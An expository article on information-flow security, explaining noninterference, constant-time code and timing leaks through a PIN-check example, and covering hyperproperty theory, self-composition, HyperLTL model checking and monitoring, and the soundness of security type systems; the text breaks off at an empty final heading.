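# Security properties as hyperproperties: noninterference, information flow and constant-time code

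## Secret data, observers and pairs of runs

Many programs compute with data that some people must not learn. A payment terminal checks a PIN, a server compares passwords, and an encryption library uses private keys. Information-flow security studies what such programs reveal about their secrets as they run. Access control does not address this problem fully. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, point out that a file permission restricts who may read a file, but not what a program does with the contents after reading them.

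The usual guarantee in this field is that if a program runs twice with only the secrets changed, an observer sees no difference. A single run can't show whether the program meets this guarantee. The guarantee constrains the whole set of runs that the program can produce, and *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) named requirements of this kind hyperproperties.

### A PIN check that leaks

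Leroy (2022), in *Tempus fugit*, a lecture on timing attacks, takes a PIN check as an example. The obvious way to write one compares the digits from left to right and stops at the first wrong digit:

```
for (i = 0; i < N; i++)
    if (guess[i] != pin[i]) return false;
return true;
```

The stored PIN is the secret input. The guess is a public input, since whoever typed it knows it. Much of the literature says "high" for secret and "low" for public. The observer is anyone who might try to learn the secret, such as a thief at the keypad with a stopwatch. A trace is the sequence of states or events that one run of the program produces.

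Suppose the thief types 5000, and consider two PINs that the terminal might hold, 5271 and 8271. The two traces are short enough to write out:

| Step | Stored PIN is 5271 | Stored PIN is 8271 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | read the first digit of guess and PIN | read the first digit of guess and PIN |
| 2 | 5 equals 5, so continue | 5 differs from 8, so return false |
| 3 | read the second digit of guess and PIN | (finished) |
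| 4 | 0 differs from 2, so return false | |

The leak is visible only when the two columns are compared. In each run, the program read only memory it was allowed to read, correctly refused a wrong guess, and printed no digit of the secret PIN. The guess and the answer were the same in both runs, but one refusal took longer, and only the secret PIN can account for the difference.

A thief can conclude from a single slow refusal that the PIN starts with 5, but only by knowing how quickly the refusal would have come if the PIN had been different. If the program took two rounds over every wrong guess, the thief would learn nothing from the same slow refusal.

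The leak is serious because it lets the thief find the PIN one digit at a time. The thief tries the ten possible first digits, keeps the one that produces the slow refusal, and moves on to the second digit. Leroy notes that this takes about 10N guesses for an N-digit PIN, while blind search takes up to 10^N. For four digits, that is about 40 guesses instead of up to 10,000. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists a router whose password check had this flaw.

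Adding a delay doesn't fix a timing leak. *Timing attacks*, a beginners' FAQ at timing.attacks.cr.yp.to, explains why this is true of both random delays and padding to a fixed time. An attacker who repeats the measurement often enough can subtract out the average random delay. Padding every answer to a fixed time is hard to do reliably on a busy computer, and when the check finishes early, the machine normally switches to other work, which then visibly speeds up.

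Leroy also tries two partial fixes to the code itself. The first checks all N digits every time and sets a flag to false at each wrong one. Setting the flag takes time, so the total time grows with the number of wrong digits, and the thief can still vary one digit at a time and watch for a change in the running time. The second adds one to a "right" counter or a "wrong" counter at each digit, so that both cases take the same time. On an idealised machine, the thief then learns nothing from the running time, but an observer who could see which way the program branched at each digit would learn which digits were right.

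So whether the second half-repair is secure depends on what the observer sees. A leakage model specifies this, for example as the total running time, every branch the program takes, or every memory address it uses. Sabelfeld and Myers note that a system protects confidential data only relative to some model of what attackers can observe. Smart cards, for example, draw their power from a terminal that may belong to the attacker. The attacker can then observe power consumption, and a program that was secure on an abstract computer with no power supply may no longer be secure.

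### Noninterference

With a leakage model fixed, the guarantee is easy to state. Noninterference is the requirement that changing the secret inputs never changes what the observer sees. Write P(p, s) for the run of program P on public input p and secret input s, and view(...) for the part of a run that the leakage model exposes. Then P satisfies noninterference if

**for every p and all s₁, s₂: view(P(p, s₁)) = view(P(p, s₂)).**

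The early-stopping PIN check violates this for an observer who can measure its running time, and p = 5000, s₁ = 5271, s₂ = 8271 is a counterexample.

The idea comes from Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), which dealt with whole computers with many users rather than single programs. The standard problem at the time was multilevel security, in which people with different clearances share a machine and nothing a highly cleared user does may become visible to someone with a lower clearance. Many "security models" already existed for this, but Goguen and Meseguer complained that the literature never explained what a security model was, and that some of the models could not handle several users cooperating to break the rules. They also disliked the existing information-flow techniques, which traced everything that might flow from one user to another and so left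 the analyst with many cases that could never happen.

They began instead with what must not happen. One group of users does not interfere with a second group if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. More precisely, for any sequence of commands the users might issue, each member of the second group must get the same output after the full sequence as after the same sequence with the first group's commands deleted. This definition already compares two runs, but its second run omits the secret activity, whereas the formula above swaps one secret for another. SRI, the institute where they did the work, credits the theory with giving military multilevel policies their formal basis.

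People who analyse programs mostly use the version with two secrets. Clarkson and Schneider explain that no version is a requirement on single traces, because whether a system may contain a given trace depends on which other traces it contains.

Strict noninterference forbids PIN checks, because the terminal must accept the right PIN and refuse the others, and the observer sees its answer. Sabelfeld and Myers discuss password checking as a case where the strict definition is too restrictive. The usual solution is declassification, the deliberate and stated release of some information about a secret. Ene, Mounier and Potet (2019), in *Output-sensitive Information flow analysis*, instead let the side effects of a run, such as its memory accesses, reveal only what the program's ordinary public output already reveals about the secret. For the PIN check, this means comparing only runs that give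 the same answer. The early-stopping loop still fails, because 5271 and 8271 both lead to a refusal but produce different traces.

### Constant-time code

Cryptographers have their own name for one instance of noninterference. Constant-time code is code that satisfies the formula above when the view consists of

- the branches the program takes,
- the memory addresses it reads and writes, and
- the inputs to any instruction whose duration depends on its inputs.

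*Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) describes a log of the program's run. Each read or write adds its address to the log, and each conditional jump adds its outcome. The log omits the values read or written. A deterministic program is constant-time if any two runs with the same public inputs produce identical logs.

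Definitions differ on the third item. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2020) includes it in the traditional meaning of "constant-time", while *Constant-time programming*, in the documentation of the cryptographic programming language Jasmin, describes a usual model that counts only conditionals and memory accesses as leaks. The third item matters on some hardware. On older 32-bit ARM chips, for example, multiplication took between two and five clock cycles depending on how many leading zero bytes one of the numbers had, according to *SoK* (Brumley, 2026), a survey of constant-time models. Division time also varies on many processors.

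According to Brumley, the meaning of "constant time" has changed with the hardware. The earliest formal model, from 2004–2005, suited smart cards and other small devices. Its observer sees only the sequence of instructions, so a program may look up a table entry at a secret position. That was reasonable on a chip without a cache, because every address took equally long to read. In the traditional model, which took shape over the same years, the observer also sees data addresses. Intel for a time recommended an intermediate model, in which the observer sees which block of memory (a "cache line") the program touches but not the position inside the block. Researchers later found ways to observe the position too. Two pieces of software can therefore both be labelled "constant-time" and provide different guarantees.

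It is reasonable to assume that an attacker sees every address and every branch, because modern processors save time by remembering what programs did recently. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, so reading an address is quick if the program has lately touched it or its neighbours, and slow otherwise. Leroy describes how a program on the same machine can exploit this. It empties the cache or fills it with its own data, lets the victim run, and then times some memory accesses to find out which parts of the cache the victim disturbed. It needs no permission to read the victim's memory. Branches also affect timing. The processor guesses which way a branch will go, based on how earlier branches went, and starts on the following instructions before it knows. If the guess was wrong, it discards that work and loses time. Pornin (2025), in *Constant-Time Code*, describes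 both mechanisms and adds that attackers can carry out some timing attacks remotely. The constant-time discipline is workable because ordinary caches respond to addresses and not to the values stored there, as Conoly and colleagues note. A program can therefore use a cache safely if its addresses and branches don't depend on its secrets.

"Constant-time" is a bad name, and Pornin calls it technically incorrect. Constant-time code may take longer on a longer message, if the length is public, and the same code on the same input may take longer on a busy machine. The property, as defined, concerns where secret data flows inside the program, so no one checks it with a clock. A program could take exactly the same number of cycles on every run and still fail by reading a table at a secret position.

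The PIN check in constant-time form, following Leroy, has no branch that depends on the PIN:

```
d = 0;
for (i = 0; i < N; i++)
    d = d | (guess[i] ^ pin[i]);
return (d == 0);
```

The `^` operation (exclusive or) compares two digits bit by bit and gives zero only if they are equal. The `|` operation (or) collects any differing bits in `d`, and a bit that has become 1 stays 1. With the guess 5000, `d` ends up as 7 if the PIN is 5271 and as 15 if it is 8271. Neither is zero, so both runs return false. The runs compute different values inside the processor but produce the same log, since both read the four digits of the guess and the four digits of the PIN in the same order. The loop still branches on whether `i` has reached N, but N is public.

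When code must choose between two computations based on a secret, Leroy's general recipe is to carry out both and select the right result with arithmetic. This works only if both computations finish, raise no errors and have no outside effects. Even then, the compiler may reintroduce a branch. Pornin shows a recent compiler recognising such a branch-free selection and replacing it with a conditional jump, because that runs faster.

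### One bad run or a bad pair

Most familiar security bugs, by contrast, can be demonstrated with a single run. Brumley describes Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, as a simple out-of-bounds read that exposed sensitive data from millions of servers. Like the PIN check, it leaked secrets, but if one trace contains a read past the end of a buffer, the program has a memory-safety bug, whatever its other runs look like. Testers can prove the bug exists by using a tool that crashes the program at the bad read. In Clarkson and Schneider's terms, memory safety is a safety property because it forbids a "bad thing" that shows up within a single trace.

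No event in the table above is a bad thing in that sense. To demonstrate the leak, a tester has to run the program at least twice with the same public input and different secrets, record whatever the leakage model exposes, and compare the records. An ordinary test suite checks one run at a time for the right answer, so it will pass both the leaky PIN check and the repaired one.

Showing that there is no leak is harder. For a four-digit PIN, a tester could run the program on every combination of 10,000 guesses and 10,000 PINs, 100 million runs in all, and check that all runs with the same guess produce the same log. A 256-bit key has too many possible values to try, so a guarantee has to come from reasoning about the program.

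That reasoning can't always give the right verdict. Sabelfeld and Myers show that whether a program leaks secret data is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly for every program. For example, a program might check whether the secret equals 1 and, if it does, run some complicated code and then change a public variable. The variable can change only if that code finishes, and no algorithm can determine whether arbitrary code finishes.

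An automatic check that always returns an answer must therefore make mistakes, and its designer can choose which kind. A sound check never accepts a program that violates the property under the stated leakage model, but it usually produces false positives, meaning it rejects some programs that satisfy the property. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a program that sets a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret, then overwrites the variable with a constant. An observer who sees only the final public values learns nothing about the secret, yet a typical type-based check rejects the program. If the leakage model also let the observer see which branch was taken, the rejection would be correct.

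## What theory proves about properties of sets of runs

The proof that no single run can reveal a leak is short, but it needs exact definitions of "system" and "requirement", which Clarkson and Schneider supply. They represent each run as a trace, which is an infinite sequence of states. If a run stops, its last state repeats forever. A system is the set of all its traces.

A trace property is also a set of traces, the permitted ones. A system T satisfies the trace property P if all its traces are permitted (T ⊆ P). "The program never writes to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, and so is "every request eventually gets a response". Checking T against P involves examining each trace on its own, without remembering the others.

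A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, each representing a permitted system. A system with trace set T satisfies the hyperproperty H if T ∈ H. Hyperproperties can therefore express requirements that compare traces with each other, including requirements unrelated to security. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a service agreement that requires the mean response time over all runs to stay below one second. A very slow run is acceptable under this agreement if enough other runs are fast.

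Noninterference is not a trace property. If it were, there would be a set P of traces such that a system satisfies noninterference exactly when all its traces are in P. Take the two traces of the early-stopping PIN check, t₁ for the stored PIN 5271 and t₂ for 8271. A system whose only trace is t₁ satisfies noninterference, because it has no second trace that could differ from the first, so t₁ is in P. For the same reason, t₂ is in P. The system {t₁, t₂} would then have to satisfy noninterference too. But it violates noninterference, because the check takes longer to refuse the same guess under one PIN than under the other, so no such P exists.

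The same argument covers testing. Whatever a tester records in a single run, a secure system could have produced it.

### Safety and liveness

A well-developed theory already divided trace properties into two kinds. A safety property forbids some "bad thing". Any violation must show up within a finite time, and no later event can undo it. A liveness property requires a "good thing" that stays possible whatever has happened so far, such as the eventual response to a request. Alpern and Schneider proved in the 1980s that every trace property is equivalent to requiring one safety property and one liveness property together. This is useful because each kind has its own proof method. To prove safety, one finds an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity that keeps falling and can't fall forever.

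Clarkson and Schneider carry both ideas over by changing what the observer has in hand. Their observer can reset the system at any time and start a new run, and so collects a finite set of finite pieces of traces, called an observation. A system contains an observation if each piece is the beginning of one of the system's traces. The two definitions are then:

- H is a **safety hyperproperty** if every system that violates H contains an observation M such that every system containing M violates H.
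- H is a **liveness hyperproperty** if, for every observation M, some system containing M satisfies H.

Noninterference for deterministic programs is a safety hyperproperty, because two runs with the same public input that an observer can tell apart violate it, whatever other runs the program has. A limit on mean response time is a liveness hyperproperty, because however slow the runs so far have been, adding enough fast ones would bring the mean below the limit.

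Every hyperproperty H is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty, which can be constructed as follows. Call an observation hopeless if no system containing it satisfies H. Let Safe(H) be the set of systems that contain no hopeless observation. This is a safety hyperproperty because any system outside Safe(H) contains a hopeless observation, and every other system containing that observation is also outside Safe(H). Let Live(H) consist of H together with every system outside Safe(H). This is a liveness hyperproperty because every observation is contained in some system in Live(H). If the observation isn't hopeless, some system containing it satisfies H, and if it is hopeless, every system containing it is outside Safe(H). Every member of H is in both Safe(H) and Live(H). Any system in both must be in H, because the other members of Live(H) are all outside Safe(H).

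The theorem sorts requirements but doesn't provide a way to check them. Clarkson and Schneider say they had no complete verification method for safety hyperproperties in general or for liveness hyperproperties. They did have one for an important special case, the k-safety hyperproperties, which are safety hyperproperties whose violations can always be shown with k pieces of traces. The 1-safety hyperproperties are the ordinary safety properties, such as memory safety. Noninterference for deterministic programs is 2-safety. For larger k, imagine a system that splits a secret into k shares, all needed to rebuild it, and must never output all k shares across its runs. If each run outputs one share, it takes k runs to show a violation. Some safety hyperproperties are not k-safety for any k, such as the requirement that, however many shares a secret is split into, the system never outputs all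 of them.

Clarkson and Schneider find that noninterference is not a safety hyperproperty when it protects against an observer who can tell whether a program ever finishes. If the program finishes under one secret and loops forever under another, no finite observation can prove the violation, because the second run might still finish with the same answer. For constant-time code, a finite observation is usually enough to reveal the difference, because a loop that keeps testing its condition keeps adding entries to the observer's log after the other run has stopped.

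### Self-composition

Clarkson and Schneider proved that a k-safety question about k runs of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety question about one run of a larger system made of k copies of the original side by side. The idea for k = 2 is older. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*, described noninterference as a property of any two executions of a program and turned it into a property of one execution by joining the program to a copy of itself. In 2005 Terauchi and Aiken extended the method to what they called 2-safety properties, which they defined informally as properties that two finite traces can refute.

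Take this program, where `pub` is a public input, `secret` is a secret one, and the observer sees the final value of `out`:

```
x = secret;
y = pub + x;
out = y - x;
```

The first step is to copy the program and rename every variable in the copy, here by adding a prime, so that the copies can't affect each other. The second is to put the copy after the original:

```
x  = secret;    y  = pub  + x;     out  = y  - x;
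x' = secret';   y' = pub' + x';    out' = y' - x';
```

The third step restates noninterference as a claim about this six-statement program: if `pub` equals `pub'` at the start, then `out` equals `out'` at the end, whatever the two secrets are. A standard program verifier can work on this claim because it concerns a single run. In the example, the first copy sets `out` to `pub + secret - secret`, which is `pub`, and the second sets `out'` to `pub'`, so the claim holds. A check that only followed the secret from `x` to `y` to `out` would have raised a false alarm.

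If the last line were `out = y`, the verifier would find a counterexample such as `pub = pub' = 0`, `secret = 1` and `secret' = 2`. This single run of the combined program contains the two runs of the original that demonstrate the leak. The same method can check constant-time code if each copy logs its branches and memory addresses and the two logs are required to be equal.

This version is hard for automatic tools, because the first copy finishes before the second starts. Consider a program that uses no secret at all and simply raises a public number g to a public power n:

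```
r = 1;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) r = r * g;
out = r;
```

The program obviously leaks nothing. But when the first copy has finished and the second hasn't begun, the verifier needs to have established that `r` is gⁿ, so that it can later conclude that `r` equals `r'`. This requires finding the invariant that `r` equals gⁱ after i rounds, and then doing the same for the second copy. The verifier therefore has to work out what the program computes, even though the question was only whether two computations agree. For a whole cipher instead of this loop, automatic tools are unlikely to find such a description.

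The usual remedy is to run the copies in step, one round of each loop at a time. The invariant is then that `r` equals `r'` and `i` equals `i'`, which a tool can infer from the variable names. Running in step works well while both copies take the same branches. It suits constant-time code because two runs with the same public input must take the same branches, so the tool can stop and report a violation as soon as they differ. If the observer sees only the final output, a branch on a secret may be harmless, and someone has to decide how to line the two runs up again. Relational program logics are systems of proof rules for lining up runs in this way.

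### What a finite number of runs can show

Noninterference for deterministic programs is a 2-safety property, so a single bad pair of runs refutes it under the chosen leakage model, and further testing cannot change that. The tester needs an exact record of both runs, because a difference between two measured running times may be noise.

In *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018), Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues proved that no finite set of traces can confirm a requirement of the form "for all runs" unless the requirement is trivial, because the next trace may always belong to a violating pair. The exhaustive test of the four-digit PIN check, with its 100 million runs, can confirm its requirement only because the tester also knows that the program is deterministic and the list of inputs is complete. With 64-bit secrets, the tester may know both and still be unable to finish the test.

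How well random testing works as a substitute depends on how many secrets produce an unusual log. If a fraction q of secrets produce one log and the rest produce another, a random pair of secrets exposes the difference with probability 2q(1 − q), since the pair must include one secret from each group.

Testing random pairs of PINs easily exposes the leak in the early-stopping PIN check. With a fixed guess, the loop stops in the first round for nine in ten random PINs, and in the second round for nine in ten of the rest. Two random PINs therefore give different logs about 18% of the time, and fifty random pairs would all miss the leak only about once in 23,000 attempts.

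Suppose a program handles a 64-bit secret correctly except for one value, for which it takes an extra branch. Here q is 2⁻⁶⁴, and a random pair exposes the leak with probability about 2⁻⁶³, or 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹. With a billion random pairs, the probability is still only about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. A tester who ran a billion pairs every second would need about 200 years for an even chance of finding the leak. If the extra branch also required one particular 64-bit public input, the tester would need about 2⁶⁴ times as long.

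If a billion random pairs of runs show no difference, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in a billion such pairs would show one. This is a weaker claim than noninterference, and the leak on a single value is compatible with it.

A leak this rare hardly matters if secrets are uniformly random and nobody can influence the value that triggers the branch, because ordinary users will almost never have the unlucky secret. But programs often compute such values from both the secret and a public input, and an attacker who chooses the public input may be able to steer the result towards the trigger. A rare leak also matters if someone planted it on purpose, since that person knows the triggering value. A random tester doesn't know it, but a tester who can read the code can easily spot a comparison with a strange 64-bit constant. Tools that run pairs of executions can use the code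 in the same way to choose their inputs.

### Nondeterministic systems

So far each pair of inputs has determined a single run. In many systems, the same inputs can lead to different runs, because the system makes random choices or a scheduler decides which of several tasks goes next. Noninterference can be extended to these systems in two natural ways, which behave very differently.

The first is observational determinism, which requires any two runs with the same public input to look the same to the observer. Any visible randomness violates it, even randomness unrelated to secrets. It is a 2-safety hyperproperty in Clarkson and Schneider's sense, so everything above still applies.

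The second, generalized noninterference, allows randomness in what an observer sees. It requires that for any two runs t₁ and t₂ of the system, there is a run t₃ with the secret inputs of t₁ and the public inputs and outputs of t₂. Any secret inputs could therefore have produced what the observer sees.

A program can output the exclusive or of a secret bit and a coin toss. If the coin is fair and the observer can't see it, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for either secret, so the observer learns nothing. Observational determinism rejects the program because its output varies from run to run. Generalized noninterference accepts it because all four combinations of secret and output can occur.

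A tester who runs this program twice might see output 0 with secret 0 and output 1 with secret 1. A program that prints its secret would give the same results. Generalized noninterference requires a run with secret 1 and output 0, which the tester hasn't seen. But however many runs the tester collects, the next could be the missing one. Clarkson and Schneider prove that all "possibilistic" requirements, under which every observation must be consistent with many possible secrets, are liveness hyperproperties. No finite set of runs can refute a liveness hyperproperty.

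A finite set of runs also cannot confirm generalized noninterference, because each new run may require another to exist. Finkbeiner and colleagues conclude that hardly any requirement combining "for all runs" with "there exists a run" can be definitely confirmed or refuted from a growing list of runs. In practice, a tester would collect statistics. If a thousand runs with secret 1 never give output 0, a leak is likely, but only assuming that output 0 would not be very rare if it were possible with that secret.

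Generalized noninterference is also a rather weak guarantee. It ignores how often each possible run occurs, so a program that prints the secret bit 99% of the time and the opposite bit otherwise satisfies it. Clarkson and Schneider discuss probabilistic noninterference, which requires every visible behaviour to have the same probability under every secret. That program violates this requirement, while a program that prints the result of a fair coin flip satisfies it. They classify probabilistic noninterference as a safety hyperproperty when the system has finitely many states, but in their model each trace can record the probabilities of its own steps, which a tester has to estimate.

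Self-composition doesn't obviously help either. Two copies of a program can represent two given runs, but generalized noninterference also requires a matching third run to exist. In *A temporal logic of security*, Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013) wrote that self-composition did not seem able to express such requirements over infinite runs. Finkbeiner's survey *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) describes a later approach that treats the problem as a game. One player builds the given runs step by step, and the other tries to build the matching run alongside. If the second player has a winning strategy, the requirement holds. But the second player has to move without knowing how the given runs will continue, so it may have no winning strategy even when a matching run exists. Extra variables that predict how the given runs will continue can provide the missing information.

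### Refinement

Programmers often start from a specification that leaves some choices open and settle those choices as they write the code. An implementation refines a specification if the specification permits everything the implementation can do. This means the implementation's set of traces is a subset of the specification's.

Refinement can't break a trace property, because if all the traces of the specification are in P, so are all the traces of any subset. It can break a hyperproperty, though, and Clarkson and Schneider give a small example. A specification lets a system output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, without determining which. The outputs 0 and 1 are both possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs doesn't depend on the secret. Suppose an implementation always outputs the secret bit. The specification allows every run of this implementation, so the implementation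 is correct, but it leaks the entire secret.

In a more realistic case, a specification might let a payroll system print employees' names in any order. An implementation that prints them in order of salary is a valid refinement, but anyone who reads the list learns who earns more than whom.

A hyperproperty survives refinement exactly when, if it holds for a system, it also holds for every subset of the system's runs. All safety hyperproperties meet this condition, because any bad observation in the subset is also in the full set, which would then violate the property too. Observational determinism is a safety hyperproperty, so it survives refinement, but generalized noninterference doesn't, because a subset may omit the third run that it requires. This is a strong practical argument for observational determinism despite its strictness, since a developer who has proved it for a design can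 later remove nondeterminism without repeating the proof.

A compiler can break constant-time code even though constant-time is a 2-safety hyperproperty. The theorem guarantees that the compiled program stays constant-time only if its traces are a subset of the source program's, with both levels using the same kind of trace. In Pornin's example, a compiler turns a branch-free selection into a conditional jump. The compiled program still computes permitted results, but under a leakage model that exposes branches, its traces contain a branch that no source trace contains. They are therefore not a subset of the source traces, and the theorem doesn't apply.

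### HyperLTL

To check such requirements by machine, one needs a formal language for stating them. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a standard language for trace properties, with operators such as G for "at every step from now on". An LTL formula describes one trace at a time. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extended it to HyperLTL by adding names for traces and the quantifiers "for all traces" (∀) and "there exists a trace" (∃). In HyperLTL, observational determinism for a single public input bit l and a single observable bit o is

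```
∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)
```

The formula means that for any two traces π and π′, if their public inputs agree at the first step, their observable bits agree at every step. For constant-time code, o would stand for the addresses and branches that the leakage model exposes. Generalized noninterference begins with ∀∀∃ instead, because it requires a third trace to exist. This switch from "for all" to "there exists", called a quantifier alternation, largely determines how hard a property is to check.

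Model checking means deciding whether a given system satisfies a given formula, which is always possible for systems with finitely many states. Finkbeiner collects the results shown below. The second column shows how the complexity of model checking grows with the number of states, and the third shows how hard it is to decide whether at least one set of traces satisfies a formula.

| Quantifiers | Model checking | Does any set of traces satisfy the formula? |
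| --- | --- | --- |
| only ∀, as in observational determinism | NL (memory grows with the logarithm of the number of states) | PSPACE (memory grows polynomially with the formula) |
| ∀ then ∃, as in generalized noninterference | PSPACE (memory grows polynomially with the number of states) | undecidable |
| two alternations, such as ∀∃∀ | EXPSPACE (memory grows exponentially with the number of states) | undecidable |

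Each further quantifier alternation adds another exponential to the complexity of model checking. This is because the basic algorithm builds an automaton that recognises violating combinations of traces, then eliminates the quantifiers one by one. At each alternation, it has to replace the automaton with one that accepts exactly what the old one rejected, which can be exponentially larger.

The problems in the first row are in NL, so they have polynomial-time algorithms. But the running time is polynomial in the number of states, and a program with one 64-bit variable can have up to 2⁶⁴ of them. Two copies side by side can have up to 2¹²⁸. Clarkson and colleagues built a prototype for a fragment of HyperLTL and called its algorithm impractical for real programs. Finkbeiner describes a more practical tool, MCHyper, for hardware circuits. It combines several copies of the circuit with a small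 extra circuit that recognises violations, and passes the result to an ordinary model checker. This is self-composition again, and it works for formulas whose quantifiers are all of one kind.

The third column matters to anyone who writes policies, because checking whether one policy implies another, or whether two can hold together, means checking whether some set of traces satisfies a particular formula. A tool can do this for policies that use only ∀. For HyperLTL as a whole, *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable* (2023) proves that no procedure can answer "yes" for exactly the satisfiable formulas, even if it is allowed to run forever on the others. Nor can any procedure do this for exactly the unsatisfiable formulas.

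Monitoring is a more modest goal. A monitor checks runs as they happen and reports violations. For a trace property it can discard each run when it ends, but for a hyperproperty it has to keep old runs to compare with new ones. Finkbeiner and colleagues store fewer runs by discarding any run whose constraints on future runs are already covered by another stored run. If all runs must look alike, one stored run is enough. Noninterference requires one stored run per public input, since runs with different public inputs may differ.

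*The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) shows that for logs organised as a tree of common beginnings, the memory needed for checking grows only logarithmically with the size of the log, however many alternations the formula has. Getting informative runs into the log is harder. A monitor inside a payment terminal could compare refusals of the guess 5000 for years without finding a difference, because the terminal holds only one PIN. Secure multi-execution, which Finkbeiner mentions in this connection, supplies the missing second secret by running several copies of the system at once with different secret inputs.

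## Evidence from type checking

A type checker reads one copy of a program once, without running it, whereas self-composition requires a verifier to reason about two copies. An ordinary type checker rejects `n = s` if `n` is a number and `s` is text, whatever values the variables will hold. An information-flow type system also labels each variable secret or public, and rejects any program in which a secret might influence a public variable.

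Dorothy and Peter Denning published an information-flow analysis in 1977 but argued only informally that it was correct. In *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (1996), Volpano, Smith and Irvine recast it as a type system and proved that every program the system accepts satisfies noninterference.

### Explicit and implicit flows

In the examples below, `l` is a low (public) variable, `h` is a high (secret) one, and `:=` means assignment. An expression is high if it contains a high variable, and low otherwise.

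The assignment `l := h` is an explicit flow, and it is easy to spot. A program can also leak through its branches. If `h` is either 0 or 1, then

```
if h = 1 then l := 1 else l := 0
```

copies `h` into `l`, although neither assignment mentions `h`. This is an implicit flow. To catch it, the checker keeps a program-counter label, `pc`, which is high while it reads code inside a branch or loop with a high condition. Chong, in lecture slides, gives `pc` two meanings: it is an upper bound on the information that affects whether a command runs, and a lower bound on the labels of the variables that the command may change.

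Volpano and colleagues attached this information to the types of commands instead of using a separate label, but Sabelfeld and Myers state that the two systems are equivalent. With `pc`, the rules are:

```
assignment    if   e : ℓ   and   ℓ ⊔ pc ⊑ Γ(x)
              then pc ⊢ x := e

conditional   if   e : ℓ   and   ℓ ⊔ pc ⊢ c₁   and   ℓ ⊔ pc ⊢ c₂
              then pc ⊢ if e then c₁ else c₂

loop          if   e : ℓ   and   ℓ ⊔ pc ⊢ c
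              then pc ⊢ while e do c
```

Here `e : ℓ` means that expression `e` has label `ℓ`, `Γ(x)` is the label of variable `x`, `⊔` gives the higher of two labels, and `⊑` means "no higher than". The notation `pc ⊢ c` means that the checker accepts command `c` under the program-counter label `pc`. A sequence of commands passes if each command passes under the same `pc`.

For `l := h` at the top level, `pc` is low and the expression is high. The checker rejects the assignment because the higher of these two labels is above the label of `l`. In the conditional, the condition `h = 1` is high, so the checker type-checks both branches with `pc` high. It therefore rejects `l := 1`, even though the constant 1 is low. If `l` were a high variable, both programs would pass.

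The type checker can check a property of two runs because it analyzes both branches of a conditional, whereas a monitor that watches one run sees only the branch taken. Sabelfeld and Myers use a program that sets `l` to 1 if `h` is odd and otherwise does nothing. When `h` is even, there is no assignment for the monitor to flag, yet the unchanged `l` reveals that `h` is even. A monitor can treat everything after the branch as secret, but then it soon labels nearly everything secret. The type checker can set `pc` back to low after the conditional because, provided the branches finish, the program reaches that point whatever the value of `h`.

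### The soundness proof

Write μ ~ ν when two memories μ and ν agree on every low variable. The theorem is:

**if the checker accepts c, μ ~ ν, and c finishes from both memories, leaving μ′ and ν′, then μ′ ~ ν′.**

The proof uses two lemmas. Simple Security says that an expression with a low label reads only low variables, so it has the same value in both memories. Confinement says that a command accepted under a high `pc` assigns only to high variables, so it leaves the low part of memory alone. The rest is an induction on the length of the first run, and these cases give the idea:

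- An assignment to a high variable changes nothing public. An assignment to a low variable has a low right-hand side, so both runs store the same value.
- A loop with a low condition behaves alike in both runs. Either both stop, or both go round again and the induction covers what remains.
- A loop with a high condition might go round three times in one run and 300 times in the other. Its body can change only high variables, so each run leaves the loop with the low memory it had on entering.

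The proof therefore keeps the two runs in step where public data controls them and lets them diverge where secrets do. It doesn't need a description of what the program computes. The checker immediately accepts the loop that raised a public number to a public power, which was awkward for self-composition, because the loop contains no high variable.

Some earlier soundness proofs defined program execution so that it updated a label on every value, then showed that the analysis agreed with those labels. Volpano and colleagues object that this leaves open whether the labels are right. Their own theorem uses an ordinary definition of execution, without labels.

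The theorem covers a small language, and adding a feature can invalidate it. Volpano and colleagues point out that allowing `l := rand()` invalidates the theorem, because two runs from the same memory can then end differently. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives a less obvious example in Java. The program computes an array index from one bit of the secret, and the index is out of bounds exactly when that bit is 0. The resulting exception skips the next statement, which sets a public bit, so the secret affects public data even though no `if` tests the secret.

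Smith also shows that three threads can each pass the rules above and together copy a secret into a public variable under any fair scheduler. Two of the threads write to the same public variable, and the secret determines which of them acts first. Later type systems include rules for exceptions and threads, and each addition needed a new proof.

The theorem also assumes an observer who sees only the final values of the low variables. Smith gives a program that loops over one of two arrays depending on a secret, and then over the first array again. The program passes the type checker when the arrays and their index are labelled high. On a Sparc server with a 16K data cache, it took twice as long when the secret was zero, because the two arrays kept evicting each other from the cache.

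### A secure program that the checker rejects

The assignment `l := h - h` always stores 0, so it leaks nothing. The checker rejects it because the expression contains `h` and is therefore high. A relational proof can show that the assignment is secure, since `h - h` has the same value in both runs.

A designer could add a rule for subtracting a variable from itself, but other secure programs would still fail to type-check because noninterference is undecidable, as Volpano and Smith point out in *A Type-Based Approach to Program Security*.

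A type checker may reject a program only because of how it is written. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands mention `if h > h then l := 0`, where `h` is secret and `l` is public. This program never does anything, yet a type checker rejects it and accepts an empty program that behaves identically.

Better analyses produce fewer false positives. The program `h := l; l := h` leaves `l` unchanged, but with fixed labels the second assignment fails to type-check. A flow-sensitive system lets the label of `h` drop to low after the first assignment. Li and Zhang obtain a similar effect with fixed labels by first transforming the program to remove false dependencies.

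### Programs that don't finish

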